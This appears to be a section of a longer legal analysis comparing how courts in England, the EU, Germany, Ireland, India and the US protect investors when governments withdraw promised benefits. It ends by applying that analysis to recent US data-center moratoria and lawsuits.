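English courts sometimes make the government keep its promises. In the leading case, Coughlan, a health authority wanted to close a hospital, so it moved Pamela Coughlan, whom a road accident had left severely disabled, and seven other patients to Mardon House, a home for disabled people. It assured them that this would be their "home for life", according to Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*. Later it decided to close Mardon House too, saying the building had become unsuitable and too expensive. In 1999 the Court of Appeal upheld an order quashing that decision, according to Oxford University Press' *Substantive fairness*.

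The judges distinguished three situations. If officials have only announced a policy, they must consider it before departing from it, and a court will intervene only if their decision is irrational. If they have promised to consult someone, the court itself decides whether they had a good enough reason not to. If they have promised an actual benefit, the court weighs the unfairness of breaking the promise against the public interest in the change of policy, and can hold them to the promise.

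Coughlan won on the third basis because the authority had made a contract-like promise to a handful of people, and keeping it would cost only money. English courts still apply the rule. In December 2025 the Court of Appeal refused to hear the Home Secretary's appeal against a ruling that held her to a promise made to one asylum seeker, according to One Pump Court's *R (HI) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*.

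A company that relies on an industry-wide policy is in a much weaker position, as Solar Century found. The British government had supported large renewable projects through the Renewables Obligation since 2002, and had indicated that new projects could join the scheme until March 31, 2017. In May 2014, after developers had built far more solar capacity than it had expected, the government proposed to close the scheme to new solar farms above five megawatts two years early. CMS's *Early Closure of RO to Large-Scale Solar PV* explains that developers got an extra year if they could show they had made significant financial commitments by May 13, 2014, the date of the proposal.

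Several solar companies sued and lost in the Court of Appeal in 2016. The court looked for a "specific undertaking, directed at a particular individual or group" that the policy would continue, and found none. The government had also promised, in a published cap on spending from energy levies, to maintain support for "existing investments". The court read those words as covering only projects the scheme had already accepted, not those still in development.

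That reading is hard on developers, since a company that has leased land and ordered panels has invested in the ordinary sense. But the cap was public, and anyone who read it could see that a rush of solar farms might exhaust the budget. The extra year also protected the developers who had committed the most. The companies complained that the qualifying date had passed before the rule became law, but Monckton Chambers' *Levy Control Framework trumps “certainty” of Renewables Obligation closure date* (2016) notes that the government chose that date to prevent a "gold rush" of developers trying to qualify. A later date would have rewarded companies for spending money after they knew the scheme was closing.

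An English court cannot use the doctrine of legitimate expectations against an Act of Parliament. Ministers who expect to lose in court can therefore ask Parliament to legislate, although a promise may still matter politically there.

### Breyer: signed contracts as possessions

Another group of British solar companies did better by claiming that the government had interfered with their property. Article 1 of the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects "possessions", and English courts can award damages when a public authority violates it.

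In April 2010 the government introduced a feed-in tariff for small installations, such as rooftop solar panels. Once an owner had installed and registered the panels, the rate was fixed for 25 years, adjusted only for inflation. Officials repeatedly promised not to make retrospective changes. On October 31, 2011, with costs falling and returns well above the intended 5 percent, the energy department proposed cutting the top rate from 43.3 to 21 pence per kilowatt-hour. Owners who registered on or after December 12 would have moved to the lower rate the following April. Companies that had expected to have five months to finish installations now had six weeks, and they abandoned many of them.

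The department never carried out the proposal, because the courts ruled in a separate case that it had no power to make such a retrospective change. Nineteen claimants then sought about £195 million for the installations they had lost. The judgment that decided the main legal questions, the Court of Appeal's *Department for Energy and Climate Change and Breyer Group PLC* (2015), shows exactly where an expectation became property. One claimant, HomeSun, put panels on people's roofs under long leases. When the department published its proposal, HomeSun had:

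- sent out 5,703 leases that customers had requested
- received 1,774 leases that customers had signed but the company had not
- concluded 1,974 leases that both sides had signed, without yet completing the installations

The concluded leases were possessions because the company had already secured them by its own work. The requested leases were not, because they were only a hope of future business. Leases that only the customer had signed were also unprotected unless they were already binding contracts. HomeSun argued that a buyer of its business would have paid something for the likely contracts too. The court acknowledged that an accountant might see little difference, but held that human rights law protects existing contracts but not likely ones.

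The companies had also relied on a legitimate expectation of receiving the old rate. The trial judge held that such an expectation was no "trump card" and had to attach to property they already held. The government did not have to compensate them for contracts they had only hoped to sign.

The department argued that a mere proposal could not interfere with anyone's property. The court looked at the proposal's practical effect and disagreed. On the assumed facts, the department knew and intended that companies would stop installing panels as soon as they read the proposal. Most proposals have no such effect, and a government can usually justify those that do. This one was hard to justify because the department had no power to do what it proposed.

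The department eventually settled for £59.9 million after the companies had sought about £240 million, according to Energy Voice's *UK Government pays almost £60million in damages to solar firms*. Solar Power Portal reported that two claimants had become insolvent before the settlement.

Solar Century and Breyer both involved cuts to solar subsidies by the same department. The main difference is that the department had the legal power to close the scheme in Solar Century but exceeded its power in Breyer. A signed contract therefore helps a claimant in an English court, but it does not guarantee compensation for a lawful change.

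### European Union: time to adapt or money

Courts applying EU law can also review national legislation, and they pay particular attention to how suddenly it takes effect. *Berlington Hungary and Others* (2015) concerned slot machines, which Hungary had allowed in both casinos and amusement arcades. In November 2011 the government increased the monthly tax on each arcade machine fivefold. It also required operators to connect their machines to a central server, and some spent money preparing to do so. In early October 2012 parliament confined slot machines to casinos. The law barred arcades from operating them from October 10 and gave arcade owners no transition period or compensation.

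The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a country may restrict gambling to fight addiction and crime, and said that a business cannot count on the law never changing. But a legislature that revokes a license to operate a business must provide either reasonable compensation or a transition period long enough for the holder to adapt, according to the court's press release, *Hungarian legislation which prohibits the operation of slot machines outside casinos* (2015). The court left Hungarian judges to apply this rule to the slot machine arcades. It added that the operators could claim damages if Hungary had committed a sufficiently serious breach of their freedom to provide services and the breach had directly caused their loss.

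Hungarian courts later ruled for the operators, according to their law firm's account in CEE Legal Matters, *Szabo Kelemen and Partners Successful for Gambling Operators in Claim for Damages*.

A government that can choose between giving notice and paying compensation has a fairly cheap way to comply. With a year's notice, an arcade owner could have sold machines, ended leases and avoided the cost of the server connection. A nuclear plant has few other uses, so its owner would recover much less of the investment with notice alone. A government that believes an activity is immediately dangerous can't give much notice and would have to pay instead.

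The rule also applies only where EU law does. The operators in Berlington could invoke it because some of their customers were visitors from other member states, which brought the ban under the EU's rules on cross-border services. The rule might not cover a ban that affects only domestic trade.

EU judges give subsidy recipients much less protection. The industry association Anie and many producers challenged the Italian solar cuts that had divided investment tribunals. In 2021 the judges ruled that EU law permitted the cuts if a "prudent and circumspect" operator could have foreseen them. They also saw the producers' contracts with the state company GSE as a means of paying the subsidy, not as a separate promise of a fixed rate. Italy's Constitutional Court had already upheld the cuts in 2017.

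### Germany: the 2010 extension and its reversal

The German nuclear case is the most detailed judicial treatment of a government that encouraged an industry to invest and then ordered it to close. In 2002, after reaching an agreement with the utilities, Germany decided to end nuclear power. Parliament gave each plant an electricity quota based on a 32-year life, and the plant had to close once it used up the quota. Utilities could transfer unused quotas to newer plants.

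The German government that took office in 2009 wanted to use nuclear energy for longer as a "bridging technology". In the autumn of 2010 parliament gave the plants additional quotas, enough for an average of 12 more years of operation. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down. Five days later the environment ministry gave notice of a moratorium on nuclear power. That summer parliament canceled the additional quotas and, for the first time, set fixed closing dates, the last at the end of 2022.

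Subsidiaries of E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. Vattenfall is owned by the Swedish state, and companies owned by the German state cannot normally invoke constitutional rights. The court made an exception for Vattenfall because the company could not otherwise have challenged the law.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of the law. The court held that the law was not an expropriation, because the state had acquired nothing from the utilities. But a law that takes away the use of property can still be disproportionate if it leaves the owner without a settlement, so the court considered three kinds of loss separately.

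The utilities' largest loss was the additional quotas from 2010, but they had no right to compensation for them. Parliament had granted the quotas for its own policy reasons, and the utilities had given nothing in return. The quotas were withdrawn within months, so the utilities could not have adapted permanently to the longer reactor lives. The court weighed this loss against the protection of life and health. The utilities pointed out that Fukushima had revealed nothing new about the safety of German reactors. The court replied that the use of a high-risk technology depends heavily on public acceptance, so parliament could respond to an event that changed only the public's awareness of the danger.

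This reasoning gives a legislature a great deal of freedom. A government that halts a dangerous industry after an accident abroad need not prove that the same accident could happen at home. However, the court said it could not settle in general how much weight public fear deserves, and the case concerned an industry that Germany had already decided to close.

The quotas from 2002 had much stronger protection. Parliament had granted them as part of a settlement, to make up for ending the plants' unlimited right to operate, so the utilities had good reason to rely on it. Under the new closing dates, Vattenfall and RWE could not use up their quotas at their own plants, while their competitors could. Vattenfall's Krümmel plant lost its right to operate after 27.36 years, although the government had meant every plant to have about 32. Letting the two companies use their quotas would have added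 roughly eight and a half years of a single plant's output, compared with the 262 years that parliament had allowed the industry in 2002. The court held that parliament had to let the companies use these quotas or provide an appropriate settlement.

The third loss was money the utilities had spent on their plants because of the 2010 extension. Parliament could cancel the extension itself without compensation, but it had to make some provision for companies that had invested because of it. Those companies could reasonably take the new law as encouragement to invest, and they did not have to expect the same parliament to reverse it. RWE, for example, said it would have closed its Biblis A plant in mid-2011 without further upgrades if parliament had not extended the plant's life.

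The court protected only spending between October 28, 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the ministry gave notice of the moratorium. The governing parties had announced the extension in their coalition agreement a year before the vote, and the bill had been before parliament since September 2010. Neither could create a legitimate expectation because, until parliament votes, the court said, "investors act at their own risk". However, a bill can weaken an investor's trust in the existing law before parliament passes it, so a company must take seriously a bill that threatens its investment.

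There is a good reason to treat restrictive and favorable bills differently. A company that hears of a restrictive bill can avoid losses by waiting. If a favorable bill created rights, governments would owe money for proposals that parliament rejected, and companies could establish a claim by spending quickly before the vote.

The utilities' spending also counted even though the extension's constitutionality had been disputed for years. The court said that such debates are common and that investors may rely on a statute until the court itself strikes it down. Some investment tribunals are much more willing to weigh public controversy against investors.

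### Vattenfall's treaty claim and the settlement

Unlike the German utilities, Vattenfall could also bring a claim against Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty. It did so at ICSID in 2012, alleging a breach of FET and indirect expropriation, among other things. It sought €4.7 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*.

Germany was slow to carry out the constitutional ruling. Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but it would take effect only after a binding response from the European Commission, which never came. The court found in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that the law had never taken effect and would have been inadequate anyway. The law required utilities to try to sell their unused quotas first, without specifying what terms they would have to accept, and utilities that refused an offer risked losing all compensation.

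In March 2021 the government signed a contract with the four nuclear utilities. The text, which the Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021) reproduces, required them to end all their proceedings, including the arbitration. The total was about €2.428 billion, according to the German government's *Energy shift*. The Bundesumweltministerium's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, the environment ministry's summary of the talks, divides it as follows:

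| Utility | For unusable 2002 quotas | For investments made in reliance on the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | None |
| RWE | €860 million | €20 million |
| EnBW | None | €80 million |
| E.ON | None | €42.5 million |

Only about 6 percent of the money was for investments the companies had made because of the extension. The rest was for quotas they had received in the 2002 settlement. The protected period lasted less than five months, and few companies can plan and pay for major work on a nuclear plant that quickly. An investor seeking protection from a German court is therefore much better off with a right it received in exchange for something than with a new policy in its favor.

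Vattenfall received about 30 percent of what it had claimed in the arbitration. Clean Energy Wire reported that Jochen Flasbarth, a senior official in the environment ministry, said the price was well below the sum at stake in that case. The arbitrators never ruled on liability, so nobody knows what the treaty claim was worth.

The contract valued both Vattenfall's and RWE's unusable quotas at €33.22 per megawatt-hour. RWE, a German company, had no treaty claim over German plants, so Vattenfall did not get a better rate than a domestic competitor by going to arbitration. The arbitration may still have encouraged the government to offer both companies more. But the constitutional ruling was clearly enough to get RWE paid. A government that settles only with foreign investors will also have trouble justifying that to its own companies.

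### Ireland and Strasbourg: a lost season

A temporary halt can leave a company with a loss and no compensation. Cromane Seafoods and O'Sullivan McCarthy Mussel Development cultivated mussels in Castlemaine harbor in southwest Ireland. They collected young mussels, called seed, and grew them for about two years under conditions that the responsible minister set each year, according to Irish Legal News' *ECtHR*.

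In December 2007 the Court of Justice of the European Union found that Ireland had failed to comply with EU nature protection rules. The government had not carried out the environmental assessments required before it could allow fishing in the harbor, so in 2008 it temporarily banned collecting mussel seed. The Irish Times' *Kerry mussel producer loses Strasbourg court challenge* reports that, as a result, O'Sullivan McCarthy had no mature mussels to sell in 2010.

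The companies argued that years of permits had led them to expect the fishing to continue, and that the state had been negligent in not doing the assessments earlier. The Irish High Court awarded damages, but the Supreme Court overturned the award in 2016. For a legitimate expectation claim to succeed under Irish law, a public authority must have made something like a promise to an identifiable person or group, who must reasonably have relied on it. The minister had made no such promise, and could not lawfully have promised to allow fishing that EU law prohibited.

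O'Sullivan McCarthy then took its case to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears claims under the European Convention. In *O'Sullivan McCarthy Mussel Development Ltd v. Ireland* (2018), the court held that Ireland had controlled the use of the company's property but had not violated its rights. As an experienced business that depended on annual permits, the company should have realized after the 2007 judgment that restrictions might follow. It also resumed fishing the year after the halt. Protecting the environment and complying with EU law were important aims, and the court found that the burden on the company was not excessive.

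The result is understandable for a business that survived, but it leaves the company to bear the loss from the government's delay. Ireland could have avoided the closure by carrying out the assessments years earlier. Windstream won damages over a similar delay, but it had a contract with a deadline and waited for years. The mussel companies had annual permits and lost a single season. A one-year halt could do much more damage to a company that had borrowed heavily or would lose its customers.

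### India: promised incentives

Indian courts are unusually willing to make a government deliver an incentive it has promised. They use promissory estoppel, which prevents someone from going back on a clear promise after another person has acted on it. In many other countries it is only a defense, but Indian companies have been able to sue a government on it since a 1979 decision about a tax exemption for a new factory.

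State of Jharkhand v. Brahmputra Metallics (2020) concerned an industrial policy in which the eastern state of Jharkhand offered manufacturers a 50% discount for five years on the duty on electricity from their own power plants. The government was to issue the necessary legal notification within a month under the policy, but it did not do so until January 2015 and applied the discount only from that date. Brahmputra Metallics claimed the discount for earlier years.

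The Supreme Court largely upheld a ruling in the company's favor. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud wrote that a state which invites investment with a public policy cannot treat the benefits as a favor to hand out when it likes. He also distinguished promissory estoppel from legitimate expectation, which Indian courts had often confused. Promissory estoppel comes from private law and depends on what the recipient did because of the promise, while legitimate expectation comes from the constitutional ban on arbitrary government and depends on whether officials behaved fairly and consistently. Jharkhand had given no good reason for the delay, which made its conduct arbitrary.

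The state policy was open to every qualifying manufacturer, so the company did not need an individual assurance like the one the English court required in Solar Century. The policy's terms were definite, though, and Jharkhand had only failed to complete the paperwork on time; it had not decided that the discount was a mistake.

An Indian government can still withdraw an incentive if it shows an overriding public interest. In Union of India v. Unicorn Industries (2019), the Supreme Court let the national government end early a ten-year tax exemption for makers of tobacco products and pan masala, a chewing mixture, because these products harm health. Promissory estoppel also does not bind a legislature. An Indian company therefore has a good claim when officials fail to deliver a benefit, but a much weaker one when parliament bans its product.

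### United States: contracts first

American courts have no general doctrine of legitimate expectations, but they do enforce government contracts. In the 1980s hundreds of savings and loan associations were failing, and federal regulators did not have enough money to pay off all the depositors. So the regulators persuaded healthier institutions to take over failing ones, and in return let the buyers count an accounting asset called supervisory goodwill toward their required capital. In 1989 Congress largely ended this treatment. Two of the three institutions that brought the leading case no longer had enough capital, so regulators soon seized them.

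In United States v. Winstar (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. The government argued that regulators could not have promised to restrict Congress's power to change the law. According to the leading opinion, they had instead promised to bear the cost if the law changed. Congress could therefore still change the law, but the government had to pay damages, which is also how many stabilization clauses work.

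Mobil Oil v. United States (2000) is closer to a regulatory halt. In 1981 the oil companies Mobil and Marathon paid the federal government $156 million for leases off North Carolina. The leases let them explore and drill if they obtained several further approvals. In August 1990 Congress barred the Interior Department from approving any exploration plan there for at least thirteen months while scientists studied the environmental effects. The companies submitted their plan that month, and the department told them it could not approve the plan.

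The Supreme Court held that the government had repudiated the contracts. The government had agreed to consider plans under the rules in the leases, which did not include a later moratorium. The companies sought restitution, which returns what a party has paid instead of what it hoped to earn. They therefore got back the whole $156 million without having to prove that they would have found oil or received permission to drill.

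Restitution avoids the difficulty that left Eco Oro and Infinito without damages, since nobody has to value a project that never opened. But restitution returns only what the government received. A developer that had spent $156 million on its own engineers and equipment and paid the government nothing would have had to claim ordinary damages and prove its loss.

A company without a contract can almost never persuade a court that an official's statement prevents the federal government from changing its position, an argument known as estoppel. In Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond (1990), a retired Navy employee had asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Officials gave him an outdated answer, and he lost six months of payments by relying on it. The Supreme Court ruled against him because only Congress can authorize payments from the Treasury. It also noted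 that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

U.S. federal agencies must consider how people have relied on a policy before changing it. In 2020 the Supreme Court set aside the government's decision to end a program for immigrants who had arrived as children, partly because officials had not considered this reliance. The government could still end the program if it gave better reasons, so the rule does more to improve agencies' decisions than to protect people who relied on the policy.

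State law governs most disputes over building projects. Under the usual vested-rights rule, a developer that has a valid permit and has done substantial work in good faith may finish the project even if the local government changes its zoning. This right is often worth more than damages. A serious threat to health or safety can still justify stopping the project.

The timing of a change in the law is crucial. In Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission (1976), the developer, Avco, had spent more than $2 million on roads, drains and other preparatory work for a coastal housing project in California. It had local approval for the development and permission to grade the land, but no building permits. A new coastal law then required a further permit. California's Supreme Court held that Avco had no vested right to build without it. The court feared that if early approvals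 were enough, a local government could lose control of land use years before anyone built on the land.

California later let cities and developers sign agreements that freeze the rules for a project. A few states give developers more protection from the start. In Washington, officials must generally judge a building project by the rules in force when the developer files a complete permit application, even if the developer has not yet spent much. This makes the outcome more predictable, but also encourages developers to file quickly when they hear a restriction is coming.

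Owners who lose on vested rights may bring a constitutional takings claim. The court then decides whether the government has taken property or burdened it so heavily that it must pay, regardless of what anyone promised.

### What each system protects

| System | What the courts protect | Remedy | Does it work against new legislation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, public law | A clear promise to a person or small group | The court can quash the decision | Not against an Act of Parliament |
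| England, human rights law | Signed contracts and other existing possessions | Damages | Courts can declare an Act incompatible but cannot strike it down |
| European Union | A licensed business facing sudden closure, where EU law applies | Transition period or reasonable compensation, and damages for a serious breach | Yes |
| Germany | Rights granted in a settlement, and spending in reliance on a law in force | Parliament must provide money, longer operation or another settlement | Yes |
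| Ireland | A promise to an identifiable person or group that the authority could lawfully keep | A court order or damages in principle, nothing in the mussel case | No |
| European Court of Human Rights | Existing possessions, against an excessive burden | Compensation in principle, nothing in the mussel case | Yes |
| India | A definite promise of an incentive on which a company acted | The court orders the benefit, unless a strong public interest outweighs it | No |
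| United States, federal | Contracts with the government | Damages or return of payments | Yes, Congress can change the law but the government must pay |
| United States, states | A valid permit and substantial work in good faith | The right to finish under the old rules | Usually, against new zoning |

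## Data centers: what governments promised and what they took back

Data centers are buildings full of computers that run cloud services and train and operate AI models. Governments have competed for them because they bring investment and tax revenue. Residents often oppose them because they are noisy and use a great deal of electricity and water, and many American towns and counties have paused or banned them. Some developers who already had permits have sued. The best-documented suits rely on the vested rights that builders can acquire under state law.

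### What governments offered

The strongest offers are signed agreements with a named operator. An Illinois program that began in 2019 has exempted qualifying data centers from state sales taxes for up to 20 years. In return, the operator must invest at least $250 million and sign a memorandum with the state's commerce department that sets out the investment and the jobs it will create. These terms resemble Romania's offer to the Micula brothers. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a guide for investors, lists written tax agreements, binding permits and allocations of grid capacity among the commitments most likely to support a treaty claim.

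Some local governments have also sold land for data centers. Trenton, Ohio, sold 141 acres to the California-based developer Prologis for $7.7 million in October 2025, according to Journal-News' *1 million-square-foot data center proposed for 141 acres in Trenton*. Selling a site for a known project plainly encourages it, but the sale alone is not a promise that the project will stay lawful.

Permits and zoning certificates usually give less protection than a signed agreement because they apply the current rules to a site without committing the government to keep those rules. Neighbors can also challenge these approvals. Quinn Emanuel reports that in 2025 Virginia courts voided the approvals for a 37-building data center campus near the Manassas battlefield. A developer that loses its permit this way has little basis to complain that the government changed its mind, because the approval was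 unlawful.

Data centers need electricity, so developers also value their place in the queue for a grid connection. In North Carolina, the utility Duke Energy told one developer that power would be available between 2028 and 2030, according to Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026). But Duke is a private company, and its assurances do not normally bind the government. The developer could also have lost its place by missing a paperwork deadline.

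General tax exemptions are a weaker basis for legitimate expectations, since a legislature can normally amend them. Quinn Emanuel counted at least 36 American states with a tax incentive for data centers in 2025, and Virginia's costs the state an estimated $1.6 billion a year. An end date makes such an offer firmer. In February 2026, India's finance minister proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centers. If enacted, the holiday would raise the same question as Spain's 25-year solar tariff.

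Governments' weakest promises are in strategies and speeches. The European Commission launched InvestAI in February 2025 to mobilize €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips each. In January 2025, Britain announced "AI growth zones", where it wants to speed up planning decisions and access to power. Neither announcement gives any company a right to a site or a grid connection. After *Solar Century*, a developer that relied only on the growth zones announcement would probably lose in an English court.

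In India and the Gulf, the best-known commitments came from the companies. Google committed $15 billion to an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India, and Microsoft committed $15.2 billion to AI infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates. Elon Musk's xAI announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. These sums indicate how much the companies could lose, but to bring a claim based on legitimate expectations, they would need to show what the host state had promised them in return.

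### What they took back

Governments have mostly restricted future projects and left operating data centers alone.

| Place | Measure | Effect on existing projects |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Two-year suspension of state tax incentives from July 1, 2026, announced by the governor in February | None, it covers only new developments |
| Dublin | Halt to new data center grid connections in 2021, lifted on conditions in December 2025 | None on connected centers, but it held up planned ones |
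| Singapore | Moratorium on new data centers in 2019, partly lifted in phases from 2022 | None on operating centers |
| Chile | Partial revocation of one project's permits | The developer had to redesign an approved project |
| United States, local votes of November 3, 2026 | Voters favored limits in 40 of 41 measures | Varies, but Trenton's ban covers a center already under construction |

Quinn Emanuel describes the measures in Illinois, Dublin and Singapore. A rule that applies only to new projects may still hurt a developer that has bought land and ordered equipment but not yet secured a connection or permit. In Dublin, such a developer could have waited more than four years and then learned that it had to install generators or batteries matching its full grid demand and, within six years, get 80 percent of its electricity from renewable sources. Ireland had attracted the industry with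 low corporate taxes and generous allowances, but offering a low tax rate does not amount to promising a grid connection.

The Singapore government had also used incentives to attract the industry before its moratorium. Even after the partial reopening, it approves few new centers and sets strict efficiency requirements. A company that already operates there may benefit because the limits keep out competitors. But if it bought land for an expansion, it would need a separate assurance about that expansion.

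Chile has the clearest case outside the United States of a developer losing part of an approval it already had. WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Dispute* mentions a revocation there without naming the company, but the description fits Google's $200 million project in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed that project's permit because the authorities had not considered how climate change would affect the local water supply. Google later said it would restart the process with an air-cooled design. If this is the case WilmerHale means, a treaty claim would be weak because a court corrected an unlawful approval and the company could still apply to build.

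*New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that American voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or only expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped projects. The rejections took nothing away from developers that already had their approvals. A company that spent money hoping for a favorable vote relied on only a proposal, at its own risk, as in the German nuclear case.

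Cities can tighten their rules without inviting a lawsuit over reliance if they exempt pending applications. Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, adopted new zoning rules for data centers in October 2026, but on November 12 its planning commission unanimously approved a project under the old rules because the developers had applied before the change. The new rules did little for residents who opposed the project, although the developers said they would try to meet as many of the new requirements as possible.

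### Trenton: a zoning certificate and a vote

Trenton encouraged its data center in 2025 by amending its zoning law to allow data centers in the relevant industrial district and selling the land to Prologis. The city began approving plans that September, and on December 16 it issued a zoning certificate confirming that the project was allowed. A resident challenged the approval in April 2026, and the city continued to issue permits until the appeal failed in June.

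Prologis is building a data center of nearly a million square feet with a planned demand of 250 megawatts, and says it has spent more than $42 million. On November 3, about 80 percent of Trenton's voters approved a charter amendment that bans data centers using more than 25 megawatts.

Six days later, lawyers for residents demanded that the city revoke the zoning certificate. Prologis sued Trenton in federal court on November 12, before the city had decided. The company argues that the amendment is unconstitutional, and that Ohio law gives it a vested right to finish the project because it received valid permits and spent heavily in reliance on them. Construction was still going on when Knobel (2026) reported the suit on November 16 in *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*.

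On the facts Prologis alleges, its vested-rights claim is strong. Unlike Avco in California, the company had more than a preliminary approval. The 25-megawatt limit also looks less like a response to an immediate danger than an order to close an unsafe plant would.

If Prologis spent much of the $42 million after the resident's appeal in April, the city could argue that the company was rushing to finish before anyone could stop it. This argument is limited because Trenton itself was issuing permits at the time, the appeal failed, and a developer that stopped work whenever a neighbor objected would rarely build anything.

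The residents doubt that the city will defend the ban vigorously. On November 19 they asked to join the case, arguing that Trenton and Prologis "actually share a common goal" (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*). Their concern is understandable, since the officials defending the ban had sold Prologis the land and approved its plans. The city has said it will defend the lawsuit.

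Residents would have even less say in a treaty case. The national government would conduct the defense, and a local group could at most ask the tribunal to accept a written submission. Prologis cannot bring a treaty claim against its own country. But a foreign company with the same facts and a suitable treaty would have a better legitimate expectations argument than any of the mining companies in Colombia had, because the city changed its law, sold the site, certified the use and kept issuing permits for one identified project.

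### Chatham County: a zoning answer in three days

In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer won with an official letter that the county had issued only days after the developer requested it. The developer, Eco TIP West, owns an industrial site of more than 400 acres and planned a 750-megawatt data center there, partly for cryptocurrency mining. The county had rezoned the area for heavy industry in 2018 to qualify it for a state program that certifies sites as ready for large projects.

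The following account comes from Eco TIP's complaint. In the autumn of 2025, Duke Energy asked for proof that the zoning allowed a data center. Eco TIP's engineer asked the county for a letter around October 27. Two days later, the company's lawyer warned the county attorney that the project would lose its place in the queue for power if the county did not answer by 5:30 that afternoon. The planning department replied the same day that the use was allowed "by right" if the site had public water and sewer service. On October 30, after the water company confirmed that it could serve the site, the planning director removed the condition.

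On February 11, 2026, Chatham County adopted a 12-month moratorium on data center permits. The county's *Data Center Moratorium* explains that officials wanted time to study the effects on water, energy and the environment before allowing any projects. The county refused Eco TIP's request for an exemption, and Eco TIP sued in April.

Eco TIP argued that the zoning letter counted as a development permit and immediately gave it a vested right under state law. It invoked North Carolina's "permit choice" rule, which lets an applicant choose to be governed by the rules in force when it applied. It also alleged that the county had rushed the moratorium through without following the required procedure, and it sought damages.

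A North Carolina state judge exempted the data center developer Eco TIP from a one-year moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. WFAE (2026) reported in August that the moratorium was due to expire in February 2027. The exemption may be worth more to Eco TIP than damages, because the company could have lost its electricity supply if it had been delayed a year.

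An investment tribunal might have been less generous to Eco TIP. The company had been spending on the project since at least 2022 and had put in more than $11 million by the time of the moratorium. It received the zoning letter only three and a half months before the moratorium, so most of the money cannot have been spent in response to the letter. Eco TIP can point to earlier permits, the rezoning and the state certification, but those show general encouragement of industry more than a promise about data centers. A developer avoids this problem under a state law that protects a permit from the day it is issued.

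A tribunal might also ask what the county thought it was approving. In its request, as quoted in the complaint, Eco TIP described data processing and hosting "comparable to a modern data center". It mentioned neither 750 megawatts nor cryptocurrency in the quoted words. The gaming company in Thunderbird lost because its disclosure was incomplete. Eco TIP has a better case because it says one of its managers explained the project to the county manager by telephone, though a written description of the whole project would have been safer.

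### Developers with less to show

Other developers have sued without such clear approvals, with mixed results. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium, partly because the company had been inconsistent about what kind of property right it was claiming. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer may correct the problem and sue again. Owning land, holding a permit, having a pending application and having only an option to buy each give a developer a different right. The Breyer judges made the same kind of distinction between HomeSun's leases.

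CBS News' *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium* reports that a developer has sued the city of Gibraltar, Michigan, alleging that officials had no lawful basis for the moratorium. If the developer can prove that, it may not need to show that anyone promised it anything.

The same kind of argument worked quickly in Hill County, Texas. RCM Hill had contracts to buy more than 800 acres, at roughly $100,000 an acre, for a 1,235-megawatt data center, according to its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026). On May 12, 2026, the county's commissioners voted three to two for a moratorium of up to one year. The company sued for $100 million on May 27, arguing that Texas counties have no power to impose such a moratorium. On June 4 the commissioners unanimously withdrew the moratorium and adopted a checklist for developers instead.

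RCM Hill had spent nearly $1 million on the project by then, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026), so it was demanding more than a hundred times what it had spent. County leaders said they lifted the moratorium to protect taxpayers. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that the company eventually dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees. The threat of a large award persuaded a small government to back down before any court had decided whether the company was entitled to damages.

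The county's top official, Shane Brassell, still called the moratorium a success. Goldenstein (2026) quotes him in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* as saying that some of the less desirable projects left during the pause. The pause also gave officials time to write the checklist. A short moratorium can therefore achieve part of its purpose even when the government cannot defend it in court.

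Developers in another Texas county sued, arguing that officials had approved their plan automatically. KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit, leaving the county free to review the projects.

*Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026) reports that more than 25 New Jersey municipalities had banned data centers by August 2026, and that two of them faced lawsuits. Andover Township had started to rezone an industrial site for a data center, but banned them a few months later after residents shouted at officials in public meetings. Its mayor said that "all the money in the world isn't worth the divisiveness". Although the township abandoned the rezoning abruptly, a planned zoning change is a weak basis for reliance.

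Monroe Township went further by repealing approvals it had adopted to permit data centers. The developer, Hexa Builders, seeks more than $300 million in a suit now before a federal court. Scarinci Hollenbeck, a New Jersey law firm, notes that Hexa relies partly on the state's "square corners" doctrine, which requires public bodies to deal fairly with citizens. This doctrine comes closer to fair and equitable treatment than any other right these American developers have asserted.

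Hexa will probably find it harder to prove its damages. Its lawyer told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the $300 million it seeks represents "the loss of the value of the project". Investment tribunals have often refused to put a value on projects that never opened, and an American court may be just as reluctant to award that much for an unbuilt data center.

### The forecast of treaty claims

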